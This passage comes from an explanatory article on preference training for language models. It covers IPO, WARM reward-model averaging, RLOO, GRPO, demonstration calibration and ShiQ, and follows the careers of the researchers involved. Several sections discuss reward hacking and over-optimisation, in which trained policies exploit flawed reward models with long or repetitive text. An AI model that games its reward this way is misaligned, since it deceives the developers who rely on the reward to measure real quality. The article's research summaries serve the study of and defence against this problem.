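The most careful comparison is in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). They tuned eight methods over the same range of settings, including at least six values of the penalty parameter for each. On Reddit summaries, an AI judge preferred IPO's output to the reference summary 91.4% of the time and DPO's 91.2%. On general instructions, IPO had the best length-corrected score with Mistral 7B, but another method, ORPO, did best overall with Llama 3.1 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that most of the advantages reported for new methods disappear once the settings of every method are tuned. It mattered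 more whether a loss compares two answers with each other, as both DPO and IPO do, or scores each separately.

*ConfPO* (2025) also lists IPO among the many variants with no consistent gain over DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), however, reports that IPO was robust on hard mathematics and science questions when training started from models that could already follow instructions.

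*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. All three over-optimised, including IPO, which was meant to limit the problem.

One possible reason is that the IPO loss is computed only on answers in the dataset. Suppose the data compare A with B and never include C. A gap of 5 fixes the ratio of A to B at 148 to 1 (again starting from equal reference probabilities), but the model can reach that ratio with 99.3% on A and 0.7% on B, or with 1.48% on A, 0.01% on B and everything else on C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO's distance from the reference policy can therefore be unlimited. Gheshlaghi Azar's team knew about this problem and assumed, for their theorem, that the data cover every answer the model can give, which is never true for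 a language model. RLHF is less prone to this problem because it measures the KL penalty on answers that the model writes during training, so a drift towards C would show up in the penalty.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can fully minimize its loss on a pair of answers and still rank them wrongly. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, multiplying the preferred answer's odds by 148 reduces the loss to zero but leaves the rejected answer almost seven times as likely. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference model, since a KL penalty is meant to stop a few comparisons from overriding it.

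### Averaging reward models

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) returned to RLHF with a separate reward model and aimed to make that model harder to exploit. Hussenot, Cideron and Ferret were co-authors. In his slides on the paper, Ramé described himself as a student researcher supervised by Ferret.

In the paper, the group made its plainest public statements on reward hacking and preference data. It warned that misalignment caused by reward hacking "can escalate into safety risks". It blamed part of the problem on the data, saying that "the binary labels in the preference dataset are noisy" because tired or poorly motivated raters fall back on easy signs such as length, bullet points and politeness. It cited an agreement rate of 72.6% between the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. It blamed the rest on the model producing answers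 unlike any that people had compared.

In their method, developers train several reward models from one pretrained language model on the same comparisons, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and sometimes the checkpoint at which training begins. They then average the models' corresponding weights to form a single network, which serves as the reward model for RL.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a bad model. It works here because all the models share the same pretraining and their weights stay close enough that the weights in between also make good models. Running every reward model and averaging their scores instead would multiply the computation by the number of models.

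Weight averaging also seems to filter out noise better than score averaging. Ramé and colleagues showed that, in a simplified two-layer network, if each training run learns a feature with probability p, the feature's influence is proportional to p when the scores are averaged and to p² when the weights are averaged. If 90% of runs learn a sound feature and 20% learn a quirk, the sound feature has 4.5 times the quirk's influence under score averaging and about 20 times under weight averaging. The theory agreed with an experiment in which the team deliberately swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score-averaged model and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

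For the main test, they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. When they used a single reward model, the scores from a separate, larger control model rose for a while and then collapsed, the usual sign of over-optimisation. With averaged reward models, the scores peaked higher and collapsed later. The best policy, trained with an average of six reward models, beat a policy trained with the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The best KL penalty was also lower with an averaged model, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the scores stopped being useful.

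A large language model supplied the preference labels and judged the results, and no person took part in those comparisons. The 79.4% therefore shows that averaging helped the policy produce outputs that the same model preferred. This is a fair test of over-optimisation, because the labeller's preferences stand in for the real goal, but it doesn't show that people would notice the same improvement. In Roit's experiment, human and automatic judgements differed by a wide margin.

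The paper acknowledges that weight averaging "does not completely eradicate all forms of spurious correlations or biases". If every reward model favours long summaries, so will the average. This follows from the p² argument, because a bias that every run learns has p = 1, and squaring 1 doesn't reduce it. Weight averaging also can't combine models with different architectures, and it discards the disagreement between models, which a developer could otherwise use as a warning that the policy is producing outputs unlike the reward models' training data.

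### Games, best-of-N, music and Gemma

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that real preferences may also contain cycles, which the Bradley-Terry scale rules out. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues, including Piot and Geist, therefore treated training as a game between policies and looked for a policy that people would judge no rival to beat. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later connected this approach with IPO by showing that a simple form of self-play is IPO run on freshly written answers. This self-play converges, but possibly with some instability, and the paper proposes a correction.

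In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate *best-of-N* sampling, in which a system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The aim was to get similar quality from a single attempt. In *MusicRL*, Cideron and colleagues (2024) applied RL to a model that generates music from text. Listeners preferred the result to the original 83% of the time when the rewards were automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the text, and 74% of the time when the reward came from users' comparisons. Combining the two kinds of reward did better than either alone. According to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), the experiments also showed that sound quality and fit to the text explain only part of what listeners like.

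*BOND*, from July 2024, lists Hussenot, Ferret, Vieillard, Cideron and Pietquin's student Sarah Perrin as authors at Google DeepMind. The published IPO paper, also from 2024, gives the same affiliation for Piot. These affiliations are too old to show where any of them works in late 2026.

Some of this research went into Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of openly available language models. The first technical report, *Gemma* (2024), describes a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model and an unnamed "novel" RL algorithm. The developers also had a stronger model compare Gemma's answers with those of baseline models, partly to guard against reward hacking.

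The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the model's RL stage used improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP, a related method from Ramé and colleagues that averages policies instead of reward models. This doesn't show which of the methods' inventors worked on Gemma 3. Some of the rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Others came from running the model's code and from checking its answers to mathematics problems against known solutions, neither of which requires predicting human preferences. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's blind comparisons, against 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. The team had also changed the architecture, the training data and the distillation from larger models, so the higher score can't be credited to any one of these methods.

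## Preference training at Cohere, and where the group is now

Pietquin, Geist and Strub all worked at Cohere around 2024. The Org, a website that lists company staff, places Pietquin at Google DeepMind until December 2023 and at Cohere for the following year, as director of research on reinforcement learning and interaction. A February 2024 paper also gives Cohere as his affiliation. It is less clear when he left Cohere. Earth Species Project's *Our 2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that he became its Chief Scientist in 2024, and The Org lists him there as visiting faculty from September 2023, so the two jobs probably overlapped.

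Strub had moved from Google DeepMind to Cohere by April 2024 and was still there in July 2025. Geist's staff profile at Earth Species Project, *Matthieu Geist*, mentions "some time at Cohere" but gives no years. He had left by July 2025, when *ShiQ* listed him and Pietquin at Earth Species Project and noted that they had done the work at Cohere.

### Replacing PPO with something simpler

Most RLHF systems of the time used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an RL algorithm from 2017. PPO treats every token as a separate action. A second network, the *critic*, predicts how well a half-written answer will turn out, and PPO makes a token more likely if it leads to a better result than the critic predicted. PPO also *clips* its updates, so once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, pushing it further in the same direction brings no benefit. Training can require four large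 networks in memory at once: the language model, its reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024), which Pietquin co-authored, concluded that "PPO is not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF". PPO's safeguards exist because an agent that starts from random behaviour gets very noisy feedback, and one bad update can ruin it. A language model has already had extensive pretraining and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates should be much less erratic.

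They tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. A setting called λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions (λ near 0) or on the reward the finished answer received (λ = 1). With a Llama model, the reward rose steadily as λ increased to 1. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it helped slightly, if anything.

Since the reward model scores only finished answers, they also stopped treating tokens as separate actions. The whole answer became one action, which makes it possible to use REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm. REINFORCE samples an answer y and changes the model in proportion to

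(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)

Here R is the reward after subtracting the KL term, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make y more probable. The *baseline* b reduces noise. If every reward is positive and b is zero, each sampled answer becomes more probable, including the bad ones, and only averaging over many samples separates good answers from bad ones.

A good baseline is the reward the model usually gets for this particular request. *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), which Wouter Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, estimates it by sampling k answers to the same request and comparing each with the average of the others:

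(1/k) Σᵢ [ R(yᵢ) − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R(yⱼ) ] ∇ log π(yᵢ)

The quantity in square brackets is the *advantage*. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. For each answer with reward 1, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is 1 − 1/3 = +2/3. For each answer with reward 0, the other three average 2/3, so its advantage is −2/3. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the answers don't change the model. The method doesn't need a critic, because the baseline is just the average reward of the other answers. Leaving out an answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the estimate stays unbiased.

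Ahmadian's team trained Pythia 6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia and Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with the datasets' reference summaries or preferred replies. The models won this often:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
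| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Treating the answer as one action accounts for at most three points of the improvement and mainly saves memory. Comparing four answers to the same request adds another six to nine points, though the extra answers have to be generated. The largest gain, 20 points, comes from changing PPO's own settings with Llama. That PPO run produced replies averaging 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, so it was probably not PPO at its best, and the 32-point gap between PPO and RLOO shouldn't be taken as typical.

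RAFT, which samples several answers and trains the model only on the best one, performed nearly as well as RLOO. But when the researchers added heavy random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell much more than RLOO's, because the noise often changed which answer ranked first.

### Group baselines since then, and the case for PPO

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which became widely used after DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with it in 2025. GRPO also replaces the critic with a group of answers to the same request. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

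Including an answer's own reward in the mean makes almost no difference. With four answers, it multiplies every advantage by 3/4, turning the ±2/3 in the example above into ±1/2, and a higher learning rate can undo this. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets 1 under GRPO and 0.53 under RLOO. GRPO therefore gives a rare success on a hard question about twice as much relative weight as RLOO does. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which Ahmadian's team had found unnecessary.

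These methods suit tasks where software can check the finished output. *CC-LEARN* (2025), for instance, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs that each answer six related questions. In one version, the model received the accuracy reward only if its program answered at least four of the six correctly.

PPO's critic may still be worth the extra compute on longer tasks. If a software agent takes 200 steps and fails, RLOO penalises all 200 equally, while a good critic could detect that the chance of success fell sharply at step 40. RLOO also needs several runs from the same starting point, which take a lot of compute on long tasks and are sometimes impossible. PPO's clipping was designed for training on data from a noticeably older policy, but in Ahmadian's experiments the policy changed slowly. The team did not test rewards given partway through an answer, or study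 reward over-optimisation, which a more effective optimiser might well reach sooner.

### Matching the score of a human answer

Strub and Pietquin worked on over-optimisation in a second paper two months later. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, started from a practical complaint about the KL penalty: nobody can tell in advance which β will work, so developers have to train the model repeatedly to find out. They changed the goal instead. For each request x they took a human-written answer y_d, scored it with the reward model, and trained the language model to get the same score:

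−( R(x, y) − R(x, y_d) )²

If the human answer scores 4.1, an answer scoring 4.0 gets −0.01, while answers scoring 5.6 and 2.6 both get −2.25. Training therefore doesn't push the model toward text that the reward model greatly overrates. Klein's SCIRL had used demonstrations to find a reward, whereas this method, *reward calibration from demonstrations*, starts with a reward and uses demonstrations to set the target score.

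The first of three tasks was continuing Wikipedia articles, with a reward for text that a frozen copy of Llama 2 7B rated as probable. Maximising that reward produced repetitive text to which the frozen model assigned a far higher probability than to anything a person had written. Imitation, by contrast, produced text that became less probable as it got longer. Calibration came within 1% of the human score and stayed there well beyond the length used in training. An AI judge's naturalness rating rose from 0.20 for the original model to 0.32, which is still low.

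To train a model to write positive film reviews, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a penalty, the model over-optimised this reward, and its reviews scored almost perfectly but had close to zero naturalness. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 fixed this, but matching the human distribution of scores required β = 0.3, and the researchers found both values only by trying many. Calibration matched the human scores without that search. The calibrated model's reviews were about as natural as those of a model trained by imitation, and more often positive.

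The third task, summarising Reddit posts, exposed a weakness:

| Summaries | Reward-model score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| RL without a penalty | 5.64 | 95 |
| RL with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
| Calibration on the score | 4.17 | 138 |
| RL with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |
| Calibration on score and length | 4.23 | 39 |

Calibrating on the score alone gave summaries more than three times as long as the human ones, because the objective didn't include length. When Rita and colleagues added length as a second reward to match, the model matched both, and they didn't have to work out how heavily to penalise each token relative to a point of reward. This is the best use of the method. The summaries are weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the AI judge rated even those from unpenalised RL as natural and accurate.

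The method needs a demonstration for every training request. Rita and colleagues suggested selecting good examples from larger datasets, having a stronger model write them, or training a network to predict the score a demonstration would have received. The method also discourages a model from surpassing the demonstrations, because an answer that scores higher than the human's loses reward whether it is really better or fraudulent. Matching people is a sensible aim for film reviews, but less so where developers want a model to do better than its demonstrators.

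### ShiQ: the Bellman equation returns

RLOO and PPO need fresh answers from the current model throughout training, and generating text takes a lot of compute. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), including Strub, Pietquin and Geist, removed that requirement in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*. They showed that IPO and ordinary policy-gradient training are both special cases of their method. The method still scored only whole answers and compared them in pairs. *ShiQ* works with single answers and can use a reward attached to any token. Its first author, Clavier, had worked closely with Geist as a doctoral student. Grinsztajn, a co-author, did his doctorate in SequeL, Pietquin's former team in Lille.

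A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Q-learning also gives every possible action a number, but treating the logits as Q-values and training them with the Bellman equation causes several problems.

With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(Q/β), so using the trained Q-values would require running the reference model alongside the new one. ShiQ includes log π_ref in the quantity the model learns, so the model's ordinary output is already the policy.

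The reference model's logits are also a poor starting point for Q-values. Adding 10 to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 10 to every Q-value there makes them inconsistent with the Q-values before and after it. So a reference model can be a good policy even if its logits badly violate the Bellman equation, and training would then start changing it even if every reward were zero. ShiQ rewrites the equation in terms of differences from the reference logits, so that with zero reward it holds exactly from the start.

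Finally, one-step Q-learning passes a reward back by one token per update, so a score at the end of a 200-token answer needs about 200 updates to reach the beginning. ShiQ adds up everything from each token to the end. For a single reward R on the finished answer, the loss at position t is

( R − β log[ π(rest) / π_ref(rest) ] − β (v − v_ref) )²

where "rest" means the answer from position t onwards, and v is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at that position. Training minimises the total over all positions. Unlike DQN, the method needs no extra copy of the network to compute its targets.

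The loss works on answers from any source because of the formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Taking logarithms of it and rearranging gives

r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = β log Z

The right-hand side contains only β and the rescaling constant Z, so it is the same for every answer to a given request. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the best probabilities at β = 0.5 were 0.881 and 0.119. The left-hand side is 1 − 0.5 log(0.881/0.5) = 0.72 for the first answer and 0 − 0.5 log(0.119/0.5) = 0.72 for the second. Any answer can be used to test the equality, whether a person, an old version of the model or another system wrote it.

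REINFORCE, by contrast, averages over answers from the current policy. To use answers from another source, it has to weight each one by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than that source was, and those weights can become very large. DPO needs pairs of answers to cancel Z, whereas ShiQ replaces log Z with v − v_ref, which is computed directly from the logits.

ShiQ is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every answer the reference model could give. IPO's theorem depends on much the same unrealistic assumption.

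Clavier and his co-authors first tested ShiQ on toy problems. On a five-by-five grid, an agent could collect a reward of 4 at one square and another of 3 at the exit. ShiQ learned to collect both. DPO and contrastive policy gradient, which learned from pairs of complete paths, reached the exit but missed the 4. All three methods succeeded when the only reward was at the exit.

The language-model tests used Cohere's 7-billion-parameter R7B. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient, without using labels for which of two answers was better, and both reached higher rewards than DPO. On BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls software functions over several turns, ShiQ beat contrastive policy gradient and a multi-turn version of DPO. However, only ShiQ could use the position of each reward. The result shows that this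 information is valuable, but it is weaker evidence of how the losses would compare if all of them had it.

All the training used fixed datasets, so ShiQ was not tested with answers generated during training. The paper also assumes a reliable reward model, though it notes that one is rarely available. The KL penalty is the only protection against a flawed reward model.

Pietquin co-wrote both *Back to Basics*, which discards the token-by-token view, and ShiQ, which restores it. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmadian and colleagues made their case in *Back to Basics* for answers with a single reward at the end, while ShiQ's clearest gains came on tasks with rewards along the way.

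### Earth Species and Cohere today

Pietquin now works on animal sound. Under his leadership, Earth Species Project introduced NatureLM-audio in 2024, a model that takes a recording and a question in plain English and answers in text. It combines an audio encoder with the open language model Llama 3.1 8B. According to the organization's *Annual Report 2025*, the Australian Museum tested the model on frog recordings without further training. The model distinguished frogs from other sounds with 99% accuracy, and it identified the species 82% of the time when tested on the five that the museum's volunteers record most.

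The organisation has also returned to something like the spoken dialogue systems of Metz. With McGill University, it built a model that exchanges calls with live zebra finches and studied interactions lasting 48 hours, compared with about ten seconds in ordinary experiments that play recordings to birds.

Geist has joined Earth Species too. His staff profile lists him as a Principal Scientist, on leave from a professorship at the University of Lorraine. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Geist, Matthieu*, includes *AVEX*, a 2026 conference paper with Pietquin on how to train models that represent animal sounds. They and their co-authors found that adding human speech and music to the training data improved the results, especially on new species and tasks. With other colleagues, Geist has continued to publish papers on imitation learning, including one from 2025 on settings with several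 agents.

Strub stayed at Cohere. According to The Org's profile *Florian STRUB*, online in early 2026, he co-heads *post-training*, the stage that includes preference training, and heads the company's European RL team. He did not co-write *AVEX*. *ShiQ*, the most recent paper described here that he wrote with Pietquin and Geist, came from their time together at Cohere, so it is weak evidence that the three still collaborate.
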